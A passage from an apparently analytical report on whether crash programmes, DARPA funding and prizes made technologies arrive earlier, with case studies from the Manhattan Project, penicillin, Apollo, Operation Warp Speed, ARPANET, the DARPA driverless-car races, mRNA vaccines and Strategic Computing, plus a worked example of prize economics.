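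Counting patents can also miss a real change in timing. If a grant leads a company to patent a vaccine in 2000 instead of 2008, the vaccine arrives eight years sooner, but the number of patents up to 2012 is the same. Azoulay and colleagues allowed for any delay between a grant and a patent so that they would not miss slow results. This suits their question, but it means that 2.7 extra patents cannot be converted into a number of years.

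Some people who worked on wartime programmes estimated how many years of progress the work had gained. Gross and Sampat quote a 1946 MIT publication that claimed five years of work on radar had advanced knowledge in the field by 25 years. The rise in patents cannot confirm that figure, because patents could have risen just as much if the funding had saved only two years. Checking it would require comparing OSRD-funded teams with rival teams that worked without OSRD's money.

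## How much time have crash programmes gained?

A crash programme is a large, urgent effort to reach one technical goal by pursuing several routes at once. The atomic bomb is the most useful case, because five powers worked on nuclear fission during the Second World War with very different levels of commitment.

### The atomic bomb in five countries

The United States was slow to commit to building an atomic bomb. In October 1939 President Roosevelt heard Albert Einstein's warning about a possible German bomb, but the first federal money for research, in February 1940, was only $6,000, according to Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*. In July 1941 British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in about two years. Lyman Briggs, who led the small committee overseeing the early American work, filed the report away without showing it to the American scientists.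 They learned its importance only when the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had replied.

The United States fully committed to the Manhattan Project in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and won it a high priority for scarce materials. Ord calculates that the country spent $15 million in the three years before that and about $1.8 billion in the three years after, more than 100 times as much. At its peak in 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people and used 0.4% of national income.

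| Country | Effort during the war | First bomb |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $15 million, then about $1.8 billion | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | About 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 | 1949 |
| Britain | Serious research from 1940, later merged into the American project | 1952 |
| Germany | About 10 million marks ($4 million) | None |
| Japan | About 100 researchers | None |

The German figure comes from *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026). Germany spent 200 times as much on its V-2 rocket. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never started building a bomb, because its scientists were studying nuclear energy in general and none of them worked out how a bomb would function.

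The table fits the idea that money decided the date, but the countries differed in other ways too. Half of the German nuclear physicists who had published before 1933 had emigrated, and some of them were helping the Allies. The Soviet Union was short of uranium and fighting off an invasion. Britain contributed to the American success by sharing its results and sending many of its scientists.

The time each country took to test a bomb after its government committed to building one is more informative. The United States took just under three years from when Groves took over. The Soviet Union took four years from August 1945, when Hiroshima showed that a bomb would work, and Ord reports that spying on the Americans probably saved it one or two years. Britain took almost six years from its government's decision in January 1947. In all three countries, the date of the bomb depended heavily on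 when the government decided to fund it.

### What parallel routes bought

In May 1942 the American programme had four ways of making material for a bomb. Three separated the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, by pushing a gas through porous barriers, spinning it in centrifuges, or bending a beam of charged atoms with magnets. The fourth used a reactor to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, a new element that chemists could then extract. The committee in charge could not tell which was most promising, so it recommended pushing all four towards full production at once. Trying them in turn would have been cheaper, but each failure would have delayed the bomb by the time spent on it.

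In November 1942 the managers dropped the centrifuge and decided to build full-scale plants for the other methods without waiting for pilot plants. Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building on 1 December, the day before the first chain reaction. Gosling writes that this haste led to intermittent shutdowns and endless troubleshooting once the plants were running.

Some of the routes helped one another. Late in the war, engineers realised that each separation method worked best at a different level of enrichment, and they greatly improved efficiency by running the methods in series. Plutonium was more of a backup in case uranium failed. Both kinds of bomb were ready by early August 1945, so either would have given the United States a weapon at about the same time. Nobody could have known that in 1942, and plutonium later proved to need a much harder design, in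 which explosives crush the metal inwards.

Dropping the centrifuge may have caused a delay. Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age* says another six months of work would certainly have solved the centrifuge's problems. That is too confident, because the wartime team was stuck on an unsuitable design.

### How many years did the Manhattan Project gain?

The most common estimate is that the Manhattan Project brought the atomic bomb forward by a decade, but nobody has supported this with a calculation. Sandberg estimated a gain of at least ten years. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, suggests "perhaps a decade", arguing that the United States would not have made such an effort unless scientists had pressed for it, and would have struggled to justify the cost after the war. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, makes the narrower claim that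 an American bomb by the summer of 1945 was unlikely without the push from Britain in 1941. Wellerstein also warns that history is too chaotic for anyone to know what would have followed if one event had been different.

Forecasts from the time do not settle how much time the programme gained. In 1941 a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton gave three to five years as an optimistic estimate for separating enough uranium, in its *Report of the Uranium Committee*. The actual date fell within that range, but the committee was advising on what a larger programme could achieve, so its estimate is little help in judging how long the work would have taken without the money. Later forecasts were too optimistic. In the Nuclear Museum's *James B. Conant's Interview*, James Conant, who chaired the committee that recommended the four routes, said the committee's target date of July 1944 was wrong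 by a year.

How much time the wartime bomb project gained depends mostly on when the United States would otherwise have committed to building a bomb, which is a political question, and only partly on physics. If a bomb would always have taken about three years from full commitment, waiting until the war ended in 1945 would have produced one in 1948, so the wartime project gained three years. Waiting until the Korean War in 1950 would make the gain eight years. A gain of ten years implies that the United States would have waited until about 1952. In each case, the gain would be larger if a peacetime project had been slower.

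Other funders could not easily achieve the same speed with money alone. Conant thought the project would have been impossible without the top priority Groves obtained for labour and materials that were also needed elsewhere in the war effort. Scientific work took only about 8% of the budget, while construction took about two-thirds. Goolsbee's warning that extra money mostly raises scientists' pay applies less to money spent on building factories.

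### A race against a programme that did not exist

The scientists who urged Roosevelt to act feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Belfield argues that this race was a mistake, because German leaders decided against a bomb project in 1942 and the American effort mainly brought a dangerous technology forward. Popp and colleagues think that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, and that it could conceivably have built a few plutonium bombs only if it had begun a determined project by about mid-1940.

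But the Americans did not know this. German chemists had discovered fission, the German army had a secret nuclear project, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it could justify the expense. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to begin, given what they knew, and Ord also considers their decision reasonable.

Not knowing whether Germany was building a bomb was a good reason to pursue a crash programme in 1942, but a poor one to continue it in 1944. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in the British project, studied German journals in the first years of the war and was reassured to find no sign of a crash programme, since the leading German physicists were still publishing on other subjects. Such papers could have been a deception, as Robert Oppenheimer warned about one of them in March 1944. But by late 1944 the physicist Joseph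 Rotblat had heard from a British colleague that there was no German bomb to deter, and he was the only scientist to resign for that reason. According to *The Nuclear Road Not Taken* (Makhijani, 2025), the Americans sped up their programme that December, after it had become clear that Germany had no viable project. By then, however, the war with Japan had become the reason to continue.

Germany was not on course to build an atomic bomb, so the American bomb did not overtake a German one. It may have overtaken the nuclear power station, which the Soviet Union first connected to a grid in 1954. Scientists in all five countries had started work on reactors before they knew that reactors could produce material for a bomb. However, the Manhattan Project also brought reactors forward. *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues, by its own account speculatively, that without the war commercial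 reactors would have come later, but in a form that more countries would eventually have adopted. If the project brought both the bomb and the power station forward, it may not have changed their order.

### Penicillin

The wartime penicillin programme aimed to produce a known drug in large quantities. Alexander Fleming had noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but few people pursued the discovery until a group at Oxford University purified small amounts of penicillin and treated a patient in February 1941. The war left British companies too little capacity to produce much more, so Howard Florey and Norman Heatley of the Oxford group took the mould to the United States that summer.

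Government scientists in Peoria, Illinois, found a richer growth medium and a more productive mould for making penicillin, while companies learned to grow the mould in deep tanks instead of shallow trays. The federal government bought penicillin for the armed forces and paid about $8 million for six factories. Companies spent about $23 million on others. In March 1942, doctors used about half of the country's penicillin on one patient. American output reached 21 billion units in 1943 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945.

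The same programme also spent heavily on trying to make penicillin synthetically, which would have made the fermentation plants obsolete. More than 1,000 British and American chemists worked on the problem, but nobody found a practical method during the war, and the first complete synthesis came in 1957. Fermentation built on methods that industry already used for other products, whereas the chemists disagreed about the structure of the molecule until 1945.

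Penicillin almost certainly reached mass production sooner because of the programme, though there is no reliable estimate of how much sooner. A Dutch company working secretly under German occupation was making small amounts by the end of the war, so the drug did not depend on American money alone. It is hard to name a technology that would have arrived before penicillin without the programme. Doctors already had sulfa drugs, and the next major antibiotic, streptomycin, was not discovered until 1943.

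### The moon landing

In May 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing astronauts on the moon before the end of the decade, and NASA did so in July 1969. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, put the cost of the Apollo programme at about $177 billion in 2023 dollars. A NASA plan from 1959, before the programme began, had forecast a landing some time after 1970. Apollo beat that forecast, but "after 1970" sets no upper limit on the time gained.

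The Soviet Union offers a rough comparison. Its leaders approved a landing only in 1964, spent less than the United States, and gave up in the 1970s after all four launches of their moon rocket failed. No country sent anyone to the moon between 1972 and the end of the century. Without the race, the first landing might have come decades later, so Sandberg's estimate of at least ten years looks reasonable here.

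Apollo also changed the order in which technologies arrived. In the 1950s, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and other planners expected to build a reusable shuttle first, then a space station, and to go to the moon from there. Kennedy's deadline left no time to build the shuttle or the station first. The first space station followed in 1971 and the first reusable shuttle in 1981. The landing achieved its political purpose immediately, but landing early did little for later space travel because NASA stopped flying to the moon in 1972 and closed the production lines.

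### Operation Warp Speed

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to deliver 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Official accounts usually put the cost at $18 billion, though some officials have given figures of up to $30 billion. The programme saved time in three main ways.

Operation Warp Speed saved time partly by running trials in parallel. It backed six vaccines based on three technologies, and helped companies prepare their final large trials while the early small ones were still under way. Regulators cut the review between the second and third phases of testing from up to six months to about three weeks, according to the Institute for Progress's *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023).

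The choice of six vaccines was based partly on probability. D'Souza and colleagues describe a model in which each of the four most promising candidates had a 28.8% chance of success. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would work was 74% (1 − 0.712⁴). But three of the four used the same technology and might all fail for the same reason, which reduced the chance to 63%. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine, which gives the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein, raised it to 66%, even though the mRNA vaccine was less likely to succeed on its own.

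Warp Speed also paid for manufacturing "at risk", before anyone knew whether a vaccine worked. Companies normally wait for approval before building much capacity, because they would lose the investment if the product failed. The third method was to order doses in advance, so that companies knew they would have a buyer. Most of the contracts committed the government to pay even if regulators later rejected the vaccine, but Pfizer refused development money and agreed to sell doses only if its vaccine was authorised.

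Pfizer is a useful comparison with Moderna, which relied heavily on federal money. Both companies began their final trials on 27 July 2020, and American regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Pfizer was not wholly independent of government support, since it had a large American order and its German partner, BioNTech, had support from the German government. But Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, and Russia and China were already vaccinating people with products developed outside Operation Warp Speed. The world would probably have had a working vaccine at almost the same time without the programme.

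Warp Speed was responsible for only part of the cut in vaccine development time from ten years to ten months, though it is often credited with all of it. Much of the saving came from earlier research on coronaviruses and mRNA, some of it funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, and from the pandemic, which made infections common enough for trials to finish quickly. Two of the six vaccines it supported, from Novavax and Sanofi, also took much longer than Pfizer's.

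Warp Speed probably did more for the date of wide deployment. Moderna was too small to pay for a large trial and new factories by itself, and it supplied a large share of early American doses. Even so, the two leading companies struggled to meet their contracts, and the country had received only 63 million doses by the end of January 2021. D'Souza and colleagues cite a model which assumes that the programme made capacity available three months earlier, and estimates that this saved the United States $390 billion. At that rate, the programme would have repaid $18 billion if it brought supply forward by about four days, so it could have been an excellent investment even if it changed the date very little.

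### Programmes that missed their goals

In December 1971 President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which authorised about $1.6 billion over three years. Campaigners had hoped for a cure by the country's bicentenary in 1976, though the law set no date. The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled in five years, which clearly drew more research effort to cancer. The age-adjusted death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, because of less smoking and earlier detection as well as better treatment. The programme's search for viruses that cause human cancer was mostly disappointing, but it had a large, unplanned benefit: it gave researchers tools that later helped them identify HIV.

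Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million. It aimed to build a new kind of computer that would draw logical conclusions using many processors at once and eventually understand ordinary language. Nobody knew how to make a computer understand language, and the project pursued only one approach. The engineers built working parallel machines, but by then ordinary commercial computers had become so fast and cheap that few people wanted specialised ones. Useful translation software came later, from statistical methods that the project had not pursued.

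Fusion power is a less clear case of funding failing to speed up a technology, because much of the planned funding never came. A 1980 US law aimed for a demonstration plant by 2000, at a cost of about $20 billion over 20 years, but Congress then cut fusion budgets and nobody built the plant. ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, is a better test. When its members signed the agreement to build it in 2006, they expected it to cost about €5 billion and start in 2016. Its cost has since passed €20 billion, and research operation is now planned for 2034.

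The American effort to commercialise breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, failed because the reactors were expensive and uranium turned out to be plentiful, so electricity companies had little reason to buy them. An American breeder had generated electricity in 1951, so the science was not in doubt. In 1971 Nixon set a goal of demonstrating a commercial type by 1980. The estimated cost of the planned reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, rose from about $700 million to about $4 billion, and Congress stopped the project in 1983 after the government and its partners had spent about $1.7 billion. France built a large commercial breeder but closed it in 1998 after years of technical trouble.

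| Programme | Did effort move? | Did the target arrive sooner? | Did it overtake a named technology? | Did the lead last until use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Yes | Yes, probably by three years or more | Unclear for power stations | Unclear |
| Penicillin | Yes | Mass production did | None identified | Does not apply |
| Moon landing | Yes | Yes, perhaps by decades | Yes: space station and shuttle | Yes, but with little later benefit |
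| Warp Speed | Yes | First vaccine hardly; wide supply probably | None identified | Does not apply |
| War on cancer | Yes | No general cure arrived | No | Does not apply |
| Fifth Generation | Yes | Not in usable form | No | Does not apply |
| Fusion power | Less than planned | Not as a power source | No | Does not apply |
| Breeder reactors | Yes | Not in wide use | No | Does not apply |

### What separates the two groups

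Existing scientific knowledge is the best supported explanation, because it also accounts for different results within the same war. D’Souza and colleagues describe an American commission that developed a licensed influenza vaccine in less than two years, building on research that began in the 1930s. Crash programmes for vaccines against anthrax and other more exotic germs were just as urgent, but they failed because scientists understood those diseases less well. The two attempts to mass-produce penicillin fit the same pattern.

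A testable goal helps managers notice when a route has failed. Groves could check whether a plant was producing enough uranium, and Warp Speed's managers could count doses. Failure is harder to spot when the goal is "curing cancer", which covers many diseases, or building an intelligent computer, since engineers can disagree for years about whether they have built one. But a testable goal does not make a problem easy. Fusion has been difficult even though researchers have always known exactly what they were trying to achieve.

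A committed buyer seems to matter most for wide deployment. Armies wanted the bomb and penicillin, and governments wanted vaccines, but breeder reactors had to be sold to electricity companies that had cheaper alternatives. A buyer cannot make up for missing science, however. A cure for cancer would have sold easily, but researchers did not know enough to develop one.

The evidence for parallel attempts is more mixed. They were valuable for the bomb and the vaccines, where several approaches were plausible and delay was very harmful. Cancer researchers also pursued many approaches at once, without finding a cure, and Apollo settled in 1962 on a single way of reaching the moon. D’Souza and colleagues argue that working in sequence may be better when each result determines what to try next, because later projects can learn from earlier ones.

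Eight famous programmes cannot show how much each of these conditions matters, especially since governments are more willing to promise purchases when the science already looks sound. Whether the science was already known is also easier to judge in hindsight. By early 2020 researchers had worked on mRNA for decades, but no mRNA vaccine had been licensed, and some experts put the chance of success near zero. A funder who backed only proven technologies would have excluded the two vaccines that most Americans eventually received.

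## Have DARPA programmes made technologies arrive earlier?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military, and governments often copy it when they want to speed up a technology. The United States created it as ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. It now spends about $4 billion a year on roughly 250 programmes. That averages about $16 million per programme, which a large private foundation could afford.

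### How the agency works

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It employs about 100 programme managers, mostly scientists and engineers who come from universities, companies or the armed forces for three to five years. A manager proposes a specific technical goal that existing methods cannot reach and, if the director agrees, hires several teams to pursue it. Contracts run in phases with a test at the end of each, so the manager can drop a team that misses its target.

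Managers can also back ideas that most experts reject, because they don't need a committee of reviewers to agree. When Dan Wattendorf started DARPA's programme on vaccines made from genetic material, most of the industry experts he consulted were sceptical, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP) in *Could we have had mRNA vaccines earlier?* Money for an unpopular idea is more likely to pay for work that nobody else would have funded.

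The armed forces are supposed to be DARPA's first customer, but the agency cannot make them buy anything. They opposed its creation, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes them as having little patience for research without a foreseeable use in a major weapon. Short staff terms are also a drawback, because the people who understand a programme can leave halfway through it.

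### ARPANET

ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet, is the agency's best-known achievement. In 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office, had three terminals in one room, each connected to a different distant computer with its own commands. He obtained about $1 million to link the computers ARPA was already paying for, so that researchers could share them. The network connected four sites by December 1969 and fifteen by 1971.

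The ARPANET used packet switching, which cuts a message into short blocks, sends each one over whatever lines are free, and reassembles them at the other end. Two people outside ARPA had already thought of this. Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation published a design in 1964 for a network that could survive a nuclear attack. Donald Davies of Britain's National Physical Laboratory had the same idea independently in 1965 and named the blocks "packets". Davies's colleague Roger Scantlebury presented the British design at a conference in October 1967, where ARPA presented a less detailed plan. ARPA then adopted the much faster lines that the British team recommended.

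The two countries had similar ideas but very different budgets. Davies wanted a national network, but the Post Office controlled British telecommunications and did not build one. The laboratory could build a network only on its own site, and parts of that network were working in 1969. The Post Office opened an experimental packet service in 1977. In France, a government laboratory demonstrated a network called Cyclades in 1973.

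Based on those two dates, ARPA brought a working long-distance packet network forward by about four to eight years. The gain could be larger, because France started Cyclades partly in response to ARPANET. It could be smaller if an American company would otherwise have built a network. But AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, declined to take over ARPANET in the early 1970s even though the network already worked.

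The years gained apply to a network for researchers. The general public hardly noticed ARPANET or its successors until the mid-1990s, and there is no comparable rival network from which to estimate how much sooner ARPA's money brought the internet into homes.

### The driverless-car races

In 2000 Congress set a goal for a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest, with nobody on board and no remote control. Fifteen vehicles started in March 2004. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered just over 7 miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held another race in October 2005. Five of the 23 vehicles completed the 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours.

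The number of finishers rose from zero to five in about eighteen months, but the first race is a poor baseline for measuring acceleration. DARPA had announced it only about a year beforehand, so many teams arrived with unfinished vehicles. Others had also demonstrated much of the technology earlier. In 1995 a car built by Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove more than 1,500 km on a trip to Denmark, with the computer in control for about 95% of the distance. That year a Carnegie Mellon car also steered itself across most of the United States while people worked the pedals.

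Finishing the desert course was also much easier than driving in a city. Shortly before the start, DARPA gave each team nearly 3,000 map coordinates marking the route, and the cars did not face ordinary traffic or pedestrians. A third race, in 2007, added traffic and junctions on a closed military base, and six vehicles finished. Google started its driverless-car project in 2009. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, fifteen years after the Stanford car's win.

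The races probably made that service possible sooner. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. David Hall, an engineer who had entered the first two races, developed a spinning laser sensor that most of the 2007 finishers used. European car makers and governments had spent hundreds of millions of euros on self-driving research between 1987 and 1995 without starting a driverless service. The case therefore passes the date test, but nobody can say whether Google would otherwise have begun two years later or ten.

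### Early money for mRNA vaccines

DARPA's *Adept/P3* dates the agency's first investment in vaccines made from genetic material, such as mRNA, to 2011. The best-known grant came two years later, when Moderna (2013) announced an award of up to $25 million. The company then had 80 employees and had not tested a drug in people, according to Xconomy's *Moderna Snags $25M DARPA Grant to Fight Pandemics With mRNA Drugs*. The money was for drugs that make the body produce antibodies, which give immediate but temporary protection. It was not specifically for vaccines, but these drugs and mRNA vaccines both depend on getting mRNA safely into cells.

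In *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) traced American public funding back to 1985. They searched for grants to the scientists behind 121 key patents and kept those on one of four essential inventions, such as the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells. After adding military and emergency-preparedness contracts, they found $337 million of directly relevant spending before the pandemic. DARPA provided $72 million of this (21%), to Moderna and the German company CureVac. The first human trial of an mRNA vaccine against an infectious disease, CureVac's rabies vaccine, began in 2013.

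IFP argues that a lack of money held mRNA vaccines back more than missing science did, because Operation Warp Speed solved many of the remaining problems within months. If that is right, a funder willing to pay in 2011 could have made the vaccines arrive years earlier. But the vaccines of 2020 also used recent discoveries. Researchers worked out the shape of the coronavirus protein that the vaccines imitate only in 2016, so the same funding ten years earlier would not have produced the same vaccine.

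DARPA's contribution is even harder to isolate. Lalani and colleagues suggest that DARPA's early investment signalled to others that the technology was worth backing. However, in March 2013 the drug company AstraZeneca agreed to pay Moderna $240 million for rights to future mRNA drugs. DARPA gave Moderna a trial grant of only $0.7 million the same month (GEN, *Moderna Therapeutics Scores Up to $25M DARPA Grant*), so Moderna could evidently attract far larger sums before the main DARPA award. CureVac had DARPA's support earlier, but its COVID-19 vaccine was only about 48% effective in its final trial, and the company withdrew it.

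Pfizer's vaccine reached patients before Moderna's. It came from BioNTech, whose founders had received German public money since the late 1990s. The vaccine also used patented American discoveries, and Lalani and colleagues trace most of the public money for basic research to the NIH.

Without any mRNA vaccines, the first Covid-19 vaccine would probably have arrived only weeks later. Britain authorised the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses a modified virus, four weeks after Pfizer's. The United States authorised Johnson & Johnson's, which works in a similar way, eleven weeks after Pfizer's. The mRNA vaccines mattered much more for wide deployment, since about 92% of fully vaccinated Americans received one. DARPA probably brought wide deployment forward somewhat by helping Moderna to prepare, but we cannot tell from the evidence how much was due to DARPA and how much to private investors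 and other agencies.

### Strategic Computing

Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent an extra $1 billion trying to build machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) describe the plan as a pyramid. Better facilities for making chips would lead to better chips, then to faster computers, then to artificial intelligence (AI) software, and finally to military machines. DARPA planned to advance every layer at once and connect them.

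DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not think Congress or the generals would pay for a general "technology base". According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, he wanted applications with deadlines. DARPA promised the army a self-driving vehicle, the air force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the navy software for managing battles. These promises helped win the money, but they also committed researchers to a timetable that nobody knew how to meet. In 1985 the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at a slow walking pace.

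The programme had most of the features that people admire in DARPA, including specific goals, several competing teams and a military customer. It also suffered from the agency's rapid turnover. The three people who did most to design it left within months of one another in 1985, and Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme.

Software was the weakest part of the programme. DARPA had hoped for a general "expert system", a program that applies rules collected from human specialists to any subject, but its researchers could only build programs for single tasks. Computers did become much faster, and the programme's leaders gradually dropped machine intelligence to pursue speed for its own sake, backing machines that used thousands of processors at once. The main supplier, Thinking Machines, sold about 90% of its computers to federal agencies and defence contractors,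 and filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

Better management would probably not have achieved the original goal. Gwern argues in *ARPA and SCI* that it was too early for much of what DARPA wanted. Japan's Fifth Generation project failed at a similar task in the same years under quite different management, which supports that view. DARPA's plan called for computers that could carry out ten billion instructions a second. Ordinary phones now exceed that, yet machines learned to see and converse well only after researchers turned to neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data.

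According to Issues in Science and Technology, calling the whole programme a failure would be misleading, because its aims were so varied and complex technologies take decades to mature. Carnegie Mellon's research on self-driving vehicles, for example, grew with Strategic Computing money, and the university later built the car that went furthest in the 2004 race. The army did not get its vehicle in the 1980s, but the spending may have helped a civilian company build a driverless car thirty years later.

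### Comparisons with firms and funders outside the agency

In 2007 Congress authorised ARPA-E, an energy agency modelled on DARPA. Anna Goldstein of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and colleagues followed 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone* reports that they compared these with 1,262 other clean-energy startups of the same age, including some whose applications ARPA-E had rejected.

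The funded companies filed patents at twice the average rate of the others, according to the University of Cambridge. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for each company's age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital. The funded companies were also more likely to survive, to raise venture capital, and to be bought or go public than rejected applicants that the agency had encouraged to submit a full application. But they did no better on these measures than startups that had never applied.

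The Cambridge research centre C-EENRG (2020) notes that the extra patents could reflect help from ARPA-E, its skill at choosing innovative companies, or both. The comparison with rejected applicants has the same weakness, because ARPA-E chose which applicants to reject. The comparison with companies that never applied could instead understate ARPA-E's effect. If companies apply mainly when private investors have turned them down, ARPA-E may have helped weak prospects catch up.

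The sample of 25 companies is small, and patents don't show when a technology arrived. But the results fit the earlier evidence that a committed buyer matters for deployment. ARPA-E has no military buyer for the technologies it funds, and its companies were no more likely than others to turn their inventions into successful businesses.

Ho, Price and colleagues (2023), in *Order in Innovation*, looked at where agencies such as DARPA enter the chain of research. They started with the documents approving eight vaccines, followed the references back through clinical trials, patents and papers, and then followed those documents' references. The resulting networks contained about 440,000 documents in total. In each network, they treated the longest unbroken chain of references leading to the approval as the critical path, the sequence of steps that sets the minimum time for the whole project.

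For Shingrix, a shingles vaccine approved in 2017, DARPA had the highest share of funded documents on that path.

| Funder | Documents funded | On the critical path | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 38 | 5 | 13% |
| GlaxoSmithKline (UK) | 61 | 3 | 5% |
| National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases | 2,803 | 67 | 2% |
| National Cancer Institute | 1,366 | 23 | 2% |

The critical path may not show what was holding the vaccine back. It is the chain with the most references, which may not be the one that took the most time. In the network for a smallpox vaccine, a single step between early papers could take anywhere from 50 to 1,300 days. References also can't show whether someone else would soon have done the same work. DARPA's figure rests on only five documents, and with two fewer its share would have been 8%. The allergy institute funded far more of the critical path in total.

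Ho and colleagues also found that research funded by DARPA and similar agencies typically appeared 2 to 19 years before approval, compared with 10 to 27 years for research funded by the largest funders. They suggest that these agencies take on risky research and pass promising results to others. Part of the difference may reflect the agencies' ages. One of them, the US Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, has existed only since 2006, so it could not have funded a paper 27 years before any of these approvals.

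### The programmes nobody celebrates

ARPANET and the driverless cars come from a portfolio of many hundreds of programmes, most of them little known. Roland and Shiman point out that DARPA's directors leave Strategic Computing out of the successes they list for Congress. DARPA commissioned their book but later withdrew its support. An office director had worried that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that a critical one would help DARPA's enemies.

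DARPA's own accounts also need checking. According to its *ADEPT*, the agency's investment in Moderna led to the first human trial of an RNA vaccine in 2019. But CureVac had begun such a trial in 2013, and Moderna had begun one in 2015. The 2019 result came from a Moderna-funded trial of an antibody treatment, rather than a vaccine, in 22 volunteers.

DARPA could be a good investment even with a low success rate, since one success like the internet could outweigh many failures. But a low success rate matters a great deal to a funder who needs one particular technology. Suppose an agency runs 20 independent programmes, each with a 10% chance of a major success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, which is what matters if any success will do. The chance that a protection chosen in advance succeeds is still 10%. To raise that to 88%, the funder would need 20 independent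 routes to the same protection, and such routes may not exist.

### Did any of the programmes change an order?

The internet is the strongest candidate for a technology that DARPA made arrive earlier. ARPANET's first rules for exchanging data could not easily connect separate networks, so DARPA paid for a new set of rules, called TCP/IP, and switched ARPANET to it in January 1983. It also paid for software that let universities use TCP/IP on their own computers. Meanwhile, the International Organization for Standardization was developing a rival set of rules, called OSI, with support from telephone companies and European governments. From 1990 even the US government required its agencies to buy equipment that could use OSI, but by then so many people used TCP/IP that few wanted to switch.

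TCP/IP overtook a named rival in wide deployment and has kept its lead for more than thirty years, so it probably passes all four tests. Without DARPA, OSI or the telephone companies' systems would most likely have spread first, but this is an inference, because OSI's committees were slow and another design might have beaten them. Early military money established one way of doing a job ahead of another, as it did with the light-water reactor.

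The other three cases do not pass the order test. DARPA hoped that driverless vehicles would save soldiers' lives, but when roadside bombs were killing American troops in Iraq, the military protected them with thousands of heavily armoured trucks, which it could buy straight away. An mRNA vaccine reached British patients before the Oxford vaccine did, but it came from BioNTech, which DARPA had not funded. Strategic Computing did not reach its main goal.

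The internet was not a case of a protection arriving before a danger either. Baran designed a packet network in 1964 so that commanders could still communicate after a nuclear attack, but the air force never built it. ARPA built its own network five years later to share expensive computers.

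## Do prizes and purchase promises bring technologies forward?

Push funding pays for research effort in advance. With pull funding, the funder names a result, lets others choose how to reach it, and pays only if someone succeeds. DARPA mostly uses push funding, although it offered prizes, a form of pull funding, in its driverless-car races. A prize rewards the achievement itself. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product on set terms if someone makes it, so the payment also depends on how much of it people use.

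*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) sets out the main economic argument for pull funding, which is that researchers often know more than a funder about whether their idea will work. A grant applicant has reason to sound confident, but a company that has to spend its own money first will be more careful. People without savings or investors can't take part, so Kremer and colleagues want pull funding to supplement grants rather than replace them. Operation Warp Speed used both (Dartmouth, *Accelerating Innovation Based on Pandemic Lessons*).

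### When is it worth entering?

A team that cares only about the money should enter if the prize multiplied by its chance of winning exceeds its costs. Suppose the prize is $10 million, each attempt costs $1 million, and each team independently has a 20% chance of reaching the target. If several teams reach it, each is equally likely to be first. With *n* teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and each team's chance of winning is that chance divided by *n*.

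| Teams | Chance that someone succeeds | Each team's chance of winning | Expected winnings per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | $2.0 million |
| 4 | 59% | 15% | $1.5 million |
| 8 | 83% | 10.4% | $1.04 million |
| 9 | 87% | 9.6% | $0.96 million |

With eight teams, each can expect to cover its costs, but with a ninth they couldn't, so only eight enter. A $20 million prize would attract 19 teams and raise the chance of success to 99%.

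Prizes work much less well for hard problems. If each team has only a 5% chance of success, even a team with no rivals can expect a $10 million prize to return $500,000 on the $1 million it spends, so nobody enters and the prize has no effect. The same $10 million in grants would pay for ten attempts, with a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. Long waits also make prizes less attractive. A company that discounts future income at 10% a year values $10 million in five years' time at about $6.2 million today.

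Teams competing for a prize often spend far more than they can expect to win. In the contest for a $10 million prize for private suborbital spaceflight, which ended in 2004, 26 teams spent a total of over $100 million. Each team spent about $3.8 million on average, for an average expected prize of $385,000. The teams must have overestimated their chances or wanted something besides the money, such as publicity or a future business. The funder paid less than a tenth of what the teams spent, but some teams might have built spacecraft without the prize.

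### A century of farm machinery contests

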